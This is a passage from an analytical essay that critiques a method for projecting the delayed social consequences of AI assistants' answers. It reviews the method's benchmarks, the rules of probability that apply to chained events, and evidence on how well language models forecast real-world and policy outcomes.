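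Another problem with the Vicuna tests is that GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model with safety training, writes the feedback Vicuna uses for its revision. Some of the improvement may come from this help rather than from projecting events. When GPT-4o-mini fills both roles, which removes this advantage, the method's loss rate rises from 9–14% to 18–23% on SafeRLHF and from 25–31% to 39–41% on WildGuardMix. Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini already has much of the knowledge about consequences that a projection could provide. If they are right, the benefit may be smaller still for the much stronger models of 2026. The judge, GPT-4o, also comes from the same developer as the projector and may favour text that resembles its own.

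None of the comparisons shows that the tree of events is necessary. Sun and colleagues don't compare it with a simpler method, such as asking the model once for a list of likely consequences and then having it revise its answer. Wu and colleagues found that merely instructing a model to think about consequences made it comply with far fewer harmful requests. Sun and colleagues also don't report results for projections of different depths, so it is unclear whether events three steps away improved the answers more than events one step away. The depth-first variant and the breadth-first search performed almost equally well, with win rates never more than four points apart. This could mean that the method is robust, or that any reasonable list of bad consequences has about the same effect.

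The benchmarks also suit the method's purpose poorly. They consist mostly of requests for overt harm, which an evaluator can spot without a projection. Conventional safety data can still be useful for measuring how much helpfulness a revision loses. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues) describes a dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs rated separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so researchers can see when an answer becomes safer but less useful. GPT-4o picks a single winner, which combines the two. If a revision for the school head dropped the bonus scheme and only listed its dangers, it could win on safety without giving him the help he asked for.

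The judge's choice is also an immediate reaction, the kind of evidence that Sun and colleagues set out to improve on. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, warns that one-shot preference tests are strong evidence of perceived quality but weak evidence of delayed harms, such as regret and growing dependence on a chatbot, which build up over many conversations. Teachers leaving two years after a bonus scheme starts would also be a delayed consequence. GPT-4o can detect that a revised answer mentions this risk, but its preference for that answer is no evidence that the revised scheme would keep more teachers.

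### The hundred new prompts

Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 100 prompts specifically to test for indirect harm. The prompts cover education, work, housing, communities and relationships, so the school head's request would fit among them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, generated the prompts, and human annotators checked them. A language model then drafted possible long-term consequences of each prompt. The annotators judged whether these led to harms recognisable by common sense, and assigned the final labels using both the drafts and their own knowledge.

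The task was to classify the prompts as indirectly harmful or not. The projection method was more accurate than chain-of-thought, best-of-N and debate, which all scored about the same. Sun and colleagues put the improvement at "over 20%", but they don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain, and they plot the accuracies as bars without printed values. If a rival method were right 50% of the time, the projection method would be right over 70% of the time if they mean percentage points, or over 60% if they mean a relative gain.

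The paper describes the whole set as 100 indirect harm scenarios and mentions no harmless control prompts. If all 100 are labeled "harmful", a program that gives every prompt this label would score 100%. Accuracy on such a set measures how many harmful prompts a method finds, but not how often it mislabels harmless ones. This is a serious gap for a method built to search for bad outcomes. With 39 events to choose from, a projector could find something worrying in a harmless request, such as one for a new school timetable or a street party plan.

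Controls would have been easy to add. For the bonus scheme, a researcher could pair the head's request with a request for a scheme that gives every teacher the same bonus, or for one that only reports average marks to the head. A useful method should raise more concern about the original scheme than about either alternative. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from matched requests for this reason, though they were testing reactions to wording.

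The labelling may also favour the projection method. The annotators read consequences drafted by a language model, and the projection method also uses a language model to draft consequences before deciding. If both models generate the same unlikely harm and the annotator finds it believable, the method's answer is scored as correct. The drafts were a sensible aid, since annotators working alone might have missed real harms. Annotators could have reduced the bias by labelling some prompts without the drafts and comparing the results.

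Labelling a prompt also leaves out the assistant's answer. The head's request leads to harm only if the answer is careless and the head follows it. A good answer might point out the usual problems with such bonuses and suggest a scheme that avoids them. A system that marked the request as harmful might refuse it, which would help neither the head nor the pupils. Sun and colleagues' revision step handles this better than their classification test because it judges an answer and tries to improve it, but they report no results for revised answers to the 100 prompts.

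### The Volkswagen case

To test whether the projector could predict real events, Sun and colleagues based the engineering manager's request on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. They left out the company's name and the year so that the model would not simply recall the scandal, though the remaining details might still identify it.

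The model's first answer explained how to build the software. The projector predicted that this answer would lead to a regulatory investigation and public outcry over the manipulated tests, and eventually to greater public trust in transparent emissions controls. After receiving this feedback, the model strongly advised against manipulating the tests and used the predicted consequences to explain why.

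This shows that the method can work as intended on at least one realistic request, turning instructions for a fraud into a warning against it. It is much weaker evidence that the projector can predict events in society. Sun and colleagues chose the case because they knew how it had ended, and anyone who knows that cheating on an emissions test is illegal can guess that an investigation and a scandal might follow. They don't report whether simply asking the model to reconsider its answer would have had the same effect. They also don't check which of the projected events happened in the real scandal, or which real events the projector missed.

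One correct prediction also can't provide an error rate. To estimate one, researchers would need to test the projector on many decisions that looked similar beforehand. Some of these should have gone well, because correctly predicting one failure doesn't show whether the projector can recognise a success. Researchers could take several hundred school bonus schemes, have the projector predict the results of each from its description, and compare the predictions with what happened to marks, staff and pupils.

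### Later tests and successors

The scores are now mainly of historical interest because all the models date from 2024 or earlier. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments with newer models. But several later projects have covered parts of the same problem, and some fill gaps in the original tests.

*Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2025) tested whether 36 models could identify risks that the prompt didn't spell out. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the top performers, reached 71% accuracy on images and 64% on text, but in repeated trials such models missed 45 to 55% of the risks. Yuan et al. attribute the failures mainly to unstable reasoning and less to missing knowledge. This partly supports using projections, because a model may have learned how teachers respond to bonuses but leave it out when answering the head, and a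 separate prompt for consequences could bring it up. But if the reasoning is unstable, the projector may also identify a risk on one run and miss it on the next. Sun and colleagues don't report how much their projections vary between runs.

*MENTOR* (2025) studies "implicit domain risks" in education, finance, management and medicine. These are dangers that a model has to infer from the setting, the people involved or the likely consequences. One example is a bullied pupil who asks for ways to retaliate when he needs support. The category is broader than indirect harm because it also includes users who hide a bad intention behind technical language. The school head fits the paper's other type of user, who means well and doesn't realise what the request could lead to.

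*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) comes closer to judging answers by their outcomes. Each of its 455 questions comes with a picture, and the danger is in what would happen if someone acted on the two together. The benchmark excludes cases that require assuming bad intentions. It scores a model on whether the model recognises the risk, whether the consequences of its answer are safe, and whether the answer is still effective. The last score addresses a gap in Sun and colleagues' tests, since a model can't do well on it just by adding warnings or refusing. Failures were widespread even among leading models. The paper also proposes a training objective that rewards a model for the final consequence of its answer.

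Wu and colleagues, too, name outcome-based rewards as a next step for their work, but they consider designing reward signals that are reliable in subtle cases a major challenge. Sun and colleagues' central hypothesis is that projected events can serve as such a signal. The only support from their tests is that another language model rated answers revised with this signal favorably.

The closest successors deal with software agents. *JANUS* (2026) trains a guard model on simulated sequences of an agent's actions to recognise a delayed risk from the first few steps and intervene before the agent does something unsafe. On four benchmarks, the guard made attacks on agents less successful and largely preserved the agents' performance on harmless tasks. Sun and colleagues did not measure performance on harmless tasks. But this work projects what an agent does on a computer, where a researcher can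 run the remaining steps and check whether the predicted harm occurs. Delayed harm is hard to test even there. According to *SafePred*, existing benchmarks for computer-using agents mostly check whether individual actions break a safety policy and contain few harms that build up or appear later.

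## What makes a projected event plausible

Sun and colleagues ask the projector for "plausible subsequent events" and then have it label how likely each one is, which is a separate question. An event is possible if nothing rules it out, plausible if it fits what people know well enough to be believed, and probable if it has a good chance of happening. In the example of the school head who ties teachers' bonuses to test scores, it is possible that he wins the lottery and doubles every bonus, and plausible that experienced teachers ask not to take the weakest classes. How probable the teachers' request is depends on the staff and on how the school assigns classes, so it can't be estimated from plausibility alone.

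Professional futurists often use "possibility", "plausibility" and "probability" interchangeably. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, argued for distinguishing the three. According to *Understanding “plausibility”* (2019), plausibility is a necessary but not sufficient test for a scenario, and there is no consensus on what it means.

The projector should write only possible events, but no step of the method checks this, so the tree could contain bonuses that the school has no legal power to pay. The projector chooses which events to write based on their plausibility. Probability is used in the likelihood labels and in an evaluator's estimate of expected harm.

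### Three meanings of likelihood

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, c)$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens and $c$ is the text before them. This number depends on how the event is worded. "Several new teachers leave the school" and "a number of recently hired staff resign" report the same event, but the model gives them different probabilities, and a longer description usually gets a lower one. The number also reflects what a writer is likely to put next, and writers don't mention events in proportion to how often they happen.

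The label that Sun and colleagues use is something else: a word, such as "high", that the model writes when asked for a judgement. Other researchers ask for a percentage instead. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios with no stated odds, such as a student sitting an exam. They asked for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100, so the researchers scored the difference:

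$$\text{Skew} = P_{success} - (100 - P_{failure})$$

Fourteen models had a positive average score, from 4.2 to 16.6 points. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism. But the formula gives the same result whichever of the two estimates is too high, so the score could also come from a tendency to overestimate the likelihood of any event named in the question. This tendency would matter more for a projector, which names a harm before labeling its likelihood.

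The scores also depended on how developers trained the models after the initial training on text. Cho and Koshiyama compared raw models with the chat versions built from them. Chat training lowered the score in all five pairs from the Qwen family and raised it in all four from the Llama family, in one case by 41 points. But when a scenario stated the odds, the models repeated them. A projector might therefore do better if the scenario stated how often schools with similar bonus schemes had lost staff.

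The third meaning is how often an event appears over repeated runs. If a projector writes 50 separate trees for the bonus scheme and new teachers leave in 40 of them, the frequency is 80%. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, use such frequencies to train a model that helps a software agent negotiate and mediate. They saved a simulated conversation at one point, had the agent take the same action from there 50 times, and grouped the other side's replies. Each group's share of the 50 runs became its probability. Because language models played the other side, a 60% chance that a buyer accepts means that simulated buyers accepted in 60% of the runs, and real buyers may accept less often.

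Any of these three numbers could match the real probability, but the only way to find out is to compare them with what happens in the world.

### Believable outcomes in the wrong proportions

For some physical events the right probabilities are known, so it is easy to compare a model's outputs with them. *PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo et al., 2026) does this for video generators, which continue a scene from a still picture. A generator can show a believable coin toss every time and still produce heads in nine tosses out of ten. *PAWBench* therefore tests whether a model can produce every outcome that could really occur (support alignment) and whether it produces each one as often as it should (probability-mass alignment).

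They tested eleven generators on 50 scenes and made 50 videos of each scene. In half of the scenes, such as a coin toss or a spinning wheel, the correct probabilities follow from the physics or the symmetry. The researchers measured the distance between the generator's frequencies $p$ and the correct probabilities $q$, summed over the outcomes $y$:

$$D = 100 \times \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

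A generator that shows 70% heads and 30% tails has a distance of 20. The average over the eleven generators was 31.2. Chance alone can't explain this, because the average stayed below 9.22 in 99% of simulations with the correct probabilities. Doubling the number of videos to 100 revealed some new outcomes but left the distance about the same. In the other half of the scenes, such as flipping a bottle, the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities aren't. For these scenes, the generators produced on average between 42% and 72% of the possible outcomes.

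*PAWBench* concerns short videos of mostly physical events and doesn't test predictions about society. But Pu and colleagues also showed the same scenes to five models that read pictures and answer in words, which makes them closer to a projector, and repeatedly asked them what would happen. Their average distances were between 35 and 42, so describing the outcome in words instead of drawing it did not solve the problem. If models misjudge how often wheels and coins produce each outcome, there is little reason to trust the frequencies in a projected staff room without checking them.

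### The conjunction rule

A chain of events has a further problem, which would remain even if every single probability in it were right. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied how people judge combinations of events. The conjunction rule states that two events together can't be more probable than either of them alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

Whenever both events happen, $B$ happens, so the rule holds whether or not they influence each other.

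When one event would explain another, people easily make the mistake of judging both together more probable than the second alone. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion made the story more convincing, though it couldn't have made the story more probable.

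Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge the chance of both. The first judgement then pulls up the second. A projector's labels, which take the earlier events in a chain as given, invite the same mistake. For a chain of four events $s_1$ to $s_4$ after the answer $a$, the probability of the whole story is

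$$P(s_1 \mid a) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1, a) \times P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2, a) \times P(s_4 \mid s_1, s_2, s_3, a)$$

Suppose that each link in a story about the school has a probability of 0.6:

| Event | Probability once the earlier events have happened | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| The head adopts the bonus scheme | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Experienced teachers avoid the weakest classes | 0.6 | 0.36 |
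| New teachers get those classes | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Several new teachers leave | 0.6 | 0.13 |

If a projected story has four steps, and each has a 60% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about a 13% chance of coming true, even though every step is more likely than not. The steps don't have to be independent for this calculation to hold, because each 60% already takes the earlier steps into account.

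The last event can still be more probable than the whole story, since new teachers leave schools for many reasons. If they have a 20% chance of leaving when the first three events don't all happen, the total probability that they leave is about 29%, though an evaluator who reads only the last label would see 60%. If the chance without the assistant's answer would also be 20%, the answer adds about 9 percentage points.

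Stories can also make a risk look too small. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios favours an outcome with one plausible chain of events over an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. The bonus scheme might fail because of a budget cut, a marking error, a union dispute or something else. None of these would make a convincing story on its own, but together they could be more probable than the story about new teachers.

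Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that language models' probability estimates often broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. More recent models do better on the conjunction rule. The five that Cho and Koshiyama tested broke it in at most 10% of cases. They did worse when the researchers strengthened the evidence step by step. This should move an estimate steadily in one direction, but in 27 to 47% of cases the estimates moved the wrong way at some point.

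Sun and colleagues never ask for the probability of a whole chain of events, so a model that follows the conjunction rule when asked doesn't solve the projector's problem. Added detail may also influence the labels. When Cho and Koshiyama added one favourable sentence to a scenario, for example that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, two models raised their estimates by 13 to 15 points. This is reasonable if the sentence is true, but the projector has generated the earlier events itself.

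### Using a scenario that will probably not happen

Companies and governments use scenario planning to prepare for several possible futures. Its practitioners would object that a story with a 13% chance of coming true can be well worth reading. Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, in *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, advise companies to develop several plausible scenarios instead of trying to predict the future. Tversky and Kahneman also accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

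A planner can use both plausibility and probability. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, criticise the either/or view that had dominated their field and argue for combining the two in more varied ways. A developer could do this by collecting plausible events and then weighting them by probability.

This is a good defence of using projections to revise answers. Advising the head to settle who teaches which class before he announces the bonus gives him only one more sentence to read, so it is worth including even if the feared story has only a 13% chance. It is a weaker defence of refusing to help him, because a refusal is sure to leave him without that help and the harm it prevents is unlikely. It also doesn't help much with training, because a developer who rewards a model for avoiding projected harms has to decide how heavily to weigh each one,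 which depends on its probability.

The defence also assumes that plausible scenarios widen people's view of the future, but some evidence suggests they don't. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked people during the coronavirus pandemic to imagine extreme outcomes for either the pandemic or the housing market in the United Kingdom. Depending on their group, participants gave high and low values that were extreme but still "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". The values for "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly, while those for "surprising" were more extreme. A developer could likewise prompt a projector for "surprising" events instead of "plausible" ones, though a language model may not respond to the word as people do.

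### The method's assumptions

A projection is a reliable guide, and not just a list of ideas, only if several conditions hold. The first is that news and books record which events lead to which, since the projector learned about society mainly from text. Sun and colleagues report a preliminary analysis in which a model with only 300 million parameters had captured such knowledge well, but they give no figures. However, newspapers tend to cover unusual events, so they are more likely to report on a school where teachers faked test results than on one where a bonus changed nothing.

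Pu and colleagues show that uneven training data can skew a model's output. They retrained a video generator on clips of a pencil falling left or right. When 80% of the clips showed it falling left, the model correctly made left-leaning pencils fall left every time, but it also made upright pencils fall left about 98% of the time instead of the correct 50%. A projector trained mostly on accounts of scandals might similarly predict too many of them.

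Projections also depend on the assumption that past patterns will hold in new situations. Derbyshire and colleagues point out that people judge a scenario's plausibility by comparing it with past events, so an event without precedent looks implausible until it occurs. If one assistant recommended the same bonus scheme to thousands of schools in a single term, teachers might react in ways that no newspaper has described. The Volkswagen case can't test this assumption because the scandal ended before the model was trained. Decisions whose results became known only after training would be a fairer test, and studies of forecasting accuracy use questions of this kind.

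Another assumption is that people act on the advice. Sun and colleagues ask what would happen "if taken", which is sensible as long as nobody mistakes the result for a forecast. Comparing two answers this way becomes misleading when people follow one more often than the other. Suppose 60% of school heads would adopt the simple bonus scheme, but only 30% would adopt the fairer but more complicated revision, and the rest would follow their own plans. A projection that assumes full adoption of both answers would overrate the revision because it leaves out the harm from those other plans.

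The method also assumes that a few described events capture enough of society to determine what comes next. Whether new teachers leave may depend on whether a nearby school is hiring, but that information appears in neither the head's request nor the answer. Developers can test how much such gaps matter by adding a fact and running the projection again. If adding a sentence about vacancies changes the label from "high" to "low", the first label relied on a guess about vacancies.

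The list must include the branches that matter. Models may not manage this even in simple cases. When Pu and colleagues asked models to predict in words what would happen in scenes with a known set of outcomes, the models named on average only 34 to 47% of them. Risk analysts sometimes add a category called "other" for scenarios nobody has thought of. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that this doesn't prevent surprises, but it does at least show that the list is incomplete. Sun and colleagues' tree has no such category. Its events can also happen together, so their probabilities need not add up to one, and a total below one wouldn't show that the projector had left something out.

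The last assumption is that the branches don't need to be weighted. Sun and colleagues don't multiply the likelihood labels along a chain or weight each harm by its probability, and they note that precise probabilities for changes in society would be hard to obtain.

Pham and colleagues give a small example of what weights can change. A seller can ask for $90 or $80. If she considers only the possibility that the buyer accepts, she asks for $90. But if the buyer accepts the higher price with a probability of 0.6 and the lower one with 0.9, and otherwise leaves, the expected revenues are

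$$0.6 \times 90 = 54 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 80 = 72$$

and she should ask for $80. In their experiments, predicting several futures with their probabilities improved the agent's results in all five simulated environments. This is good evidence that weights are useful when they fit the situation. Language models played the people in these environments, however, so a developer would still need another source of weights for real teachers or real customers.

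### Errors in the projected events

Sun and colleagues inspected some of their projections and sorted the errors by type. They don't define the types, so the examples from the school are only illustrations.

| Type of error | Share of the errors found | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 71.6% | New teachers leave because average marks rose |
| Logical | 16.2% | The head cancels the scheme, and teachers collect its bonuses the next year |
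| Temporal | 5.4% | Teachers react to the results within days, though the exams are months away |
| Factual | 1.4% | The projection names an education law that doesn't exist |
| Other | 5.4% | |

These figures are shares of the errors, not error rates, so the 71.6% doesn't mean that most of the causal links were wrong. Sun and colleagues don't state how many errors they found or how many events they inspected. The percentages would fit a total of 74 errors, 53 of them causal and one factual, which would make the projections useless if they came from 100 events but would be a good result for 10,000.

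Sun and colleagues conclude from the table that causality is the most critical challenge for coherent and believable projections. They may be right, but each error type's share also depends on how many chances there are to make that error. Every projected event has a causal link to an earlier one, while few contain a fact about the present that an inspector could look up. To address the causal errors, Sun and colleagues suggest sorting events into fixed categories, such as voting, so that a statistical model could represent how one kind of event leads to another. Such a model could also include the missing probabilities, if there are data to estimate them.

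Inspecting a projection tests its plausibility. A careful reader can notice when an event doesn't follow from the one before it or contradicts another. A reader who checks only for these flaws would miss a consistent story that turns out to be false.

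## How well language models predict social consequences

Checking whether a consistent story is also true requires comparing it with what happened. The cleanest way is to record a model's predictions, wait, and then score them. For a school bonus scheme this could take three years, which is too long for researchers who want to compare new models every few months. They often use backtesting instead, where they limit a model to what people knew at some past date and ask it about events between then and now.

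### Backtesting and leaked outcomes

A backtest is fair only if the model's training data doesn't include the outcomes. Developers publish a cut-off date for each model's training data, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn against relying on it. A version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. A safer rule is to use only events from after the model's release.

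Web search can reveal the outcome a model is supposed to predict. Search engines can restrict results to a period, but website owners edit old pages, and the ranking reflects what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

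The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. For example, a researcher in 2026 might test a model by asking whether a bonus scheme from 2022 will last ten years. The researcher can already grade the answer only if the scheme has ended, so a model that recognizes the question as a test can safely answer no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be worked out this way.

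Questions written from old news articles have a different problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such set, even simple classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions. A backtest that took its bonus schemes from newspapers would similarly contain too many scandals, and a projector that always predicted trouble would score well.

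### Questions with a date and a clear answer

The best evidence comes from questions about events that have not happened yet, since no model can have read the answers. In ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, models estimate the probabilities of such events. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from templates filled with data such as share prices.

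In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and answered different questions from the current systems, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects more strongly to the old human baseline, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

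ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

$$B = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The benchmark adjusts this score for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index, $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores about 50.

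On the market questions, most entrants can see the market's price, which is itself a forecast that many people have contributed to. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, worked out how much the price helps:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
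| Anyone who simply copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close.

The row without the market price is the most relevant one for a model that projects social consequences, because no market has set a price on, for example, whether experienced teachers will avoid the weakest classes. In that row, ForecastBench's own models did barely better than someone who always answers 50%. These models lacked the search tools and other aids that competition entries may use, so the best systems would probably score higher without a price, but these figures don't show by how much.

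The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament that gives better evidence of independent skill, because it hides its professional forecasters' predictions from the bots. In spring 2026, a team of the ten best bots answered 99 of the same questions as a team of ten professionals. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
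| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Chance could easily explain the gaps in both 2026 seasons. Even so, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, however.

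These results mostly come from forecasts of events no more than a few months ahead. The spring tournament's questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, all resolved between January and May. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. ForecastBench adds a new system to its main ranking 50 days after submission, so the system's first scores come from questions that resolved within weeks.

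The systems that do well also differ from a typical projector. The developer of the spring tournament's winning bot says it searches the news through several services and combines the results of several runs. Metaculus entered more than 60 bots of its own, which used different models with the same standard prompt, and none reached the top ten. The prompt includes the advice that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Sun and colleagues ask their projector for subsequent events, so it has no natural way to answer that little will change.

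A tournament also gives forecasters the events to predict, while a projector has to think of them. More importantly, a forecast can be accurate without identifying causes. In the earlier example of the bonus scheme, new teachers had a 20% chance of leaving without it and a 29% chance with it. A tournament could check whether events given a 29% chance happened about 29% of the time, but it would not check the 9-point difference, which an evaluator needs to judge the assistant's answer.

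### The effects of policies

Economists estimate the effects of real policies, so their published findings can be used to test how well language models predict such effects. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collected 40 of these findings and sorted them by whether an informed layperson would expect the result. An obvious finding is that expanding Medicaid increases the use of healthcare. A counter-intuitive one is that when daycare centres began to fine parents for picking up their children late, more parents came late. The usual explanation is that the fine turned a moral obligation into a service that parents could pay for.

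Counter-intuitive effects matter a great deal for indirect harm. Suppose a nursery manager asks an assistant how to stop parents arriving late, and the assistant suggests a fine. An evaluator would probably approve the answer. A projector with the same intuitions would predict fewer late parents and approve it too, so the projection would add nothing. When a harm is intuitive, a careful evaluator has a good chance of noticing it without a projection.

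Some indirect harms are less surprising. Most people readily believe that teachers may avoid the weakest classes once somebody mentions it. In such cases, a projector can help by raising a consequence that a hurried evaluator overlooked, even if its judgment is no better than the evaluator's.

He tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 40 cases, with five kinds of prompt and ten repetitions of each, for 8,000 trials. Overall accuracy was 79.6%, but 14 of the cases were yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to at least 13 of these was no. In the other 26 cases, the model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Accuracy on these was 69.3%.

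Averaged over all prompts, the models did about equally well on counter-intuitive cases (69%) and obvious ones (68.2%), which seems to contradict the paper's main claim. The results for each prompt explain this apparent contradiction. The figures below for the other 18 cases are calculated from the published averages.

| Prompt | 8 counter-intuitive cases | Other 18 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 70% | 73% |
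| "You are an experienced econometrician" (paraphrased) | 65% | 48% |
| Reason step by step about causes | 84% | 97% |
| Follow a detailed template for causal reasoning | 85% | 98% |
| Analysts supposedly agree that the policy had no effect | 42% | 31% |

When asked directly, the models were about as accurate on surprising findings as on unsurprising ones. Reasoning step by step helped with both, but it helped less with the surprising findings, where the models were still wrong about 16% of the time, compared with 3% for the unsurprising ones. The econometrician and false-consensus prompts lowered accuracy more on the unsurprising findings, which hid this gap in the overall average. Making a projection also requires the model to write out causes and effects, so the step-by-step results are probably the best guide to how well a projector would do.

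The gap between obvious and surprising cases is based on only eight surprising ones, and the models did much worse on two of these than on the rest. Across all prompts, they were right 39% of the time about the daycare fines and 38% of the time about laws that let people carry concealed handguns, which the benchmark counts as increasing violent crime. They averaged about 79% on the other six, better than on the obvious cases. Researchers still debate some of these findings, including the one on handguns, as He notes. The three people who checked which cases were obvious and which were surprising agreed only moderately with one another.

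Newer models may have less trouble with counter-intuitive findings. Across all prompts, GPT-5.2 was right in 94.5% of the counter-intuitive cases that had three possible answers, compared with 43.2% for GPT-4.1, released in 2025. But GPT-5.2 may also have memorized the studies better. The findings were deliberately chosen to be prominent enough that they were probably in the models' training data. How often other researchers had cited a finding did not predict whether the models got it right, which suggests that memorization doesn't fully explain the results. The benchmark still can't show how well a model would predict the effects of a policy that nobody has studied yet.

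Taking the majority answer from ten repetitions raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake. If a projector generates 50 trees for the nursery's fine and predicts fewer late parents in 45 of them, the 90% may only measure how consistently the model repeats an error. The false consensus lowered accuracy sharply, so a user who writes "everyone agrees this will make no difference" could change the projection without adding any evidence.

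*Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) appears to test the task more directly. Its benchmark of 96 public policies tests whether a method can recognise side effects, such as people gaming the rules, burdens moving to weaker groups or irreversible changes, and then judge whether each policy should go ahead, change, start as a pilot or stop. A "side-effect simulator" scored 0.945 out of 1 on the combined measure, ahead of a causal-loop method at 0.879, a risk register at 0.838 and a "generic LLM critique" at 0.770.

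We can learn almost nothing about language models from these scores, because the program that produced them applies fixed rules to a table in which each policy already has values for attributes such as gaming risk, cost shifting and reversibility. Even the "LLM critique" is one of these rule-based methods. Someone had to judge the likely side effects before the simulator started, whereas a projector would have to make those judgments itself. Nobody compared the values with the policies' actual effects, and no independent experts coded the cases.

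The benchmark does show that a simulator can score well on finding side effects by predicting too many of them. In a separate check, the simulator found every important type of side effect, but only because it flagged all seven types for every policy, and just 42% of its flags were correct. When Shu limited it to the two most prominent types per policy, it found 74% of the important ones and 79% of its flags were correct. Sun and colleagues' test on 100 prompts has the same weakness if it contains no harmless controls.

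### Caution about causes when giving advice

A model that can identify weak evidence for a causal claim may still not mention the weakness when someone wants practical advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested this with six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In one, labour costs were on average 15% lower at firms using AI. These firms may be larger or belong to different industries, so the figure doesn't show that AI lowered the costs.

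Okumura gave four models from 2026 the same facts with two different prompts, one asking for an academic analysis and the other for management advice to present at a meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific reason to doubt the causal link, such as a difference between the firms. With the academic prompt, 92 to 100% of responses were cautious, depending on the model. With the practical prompt, only 7 to 18% were. Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the share of cautious responses rose to between 73 and 100%.

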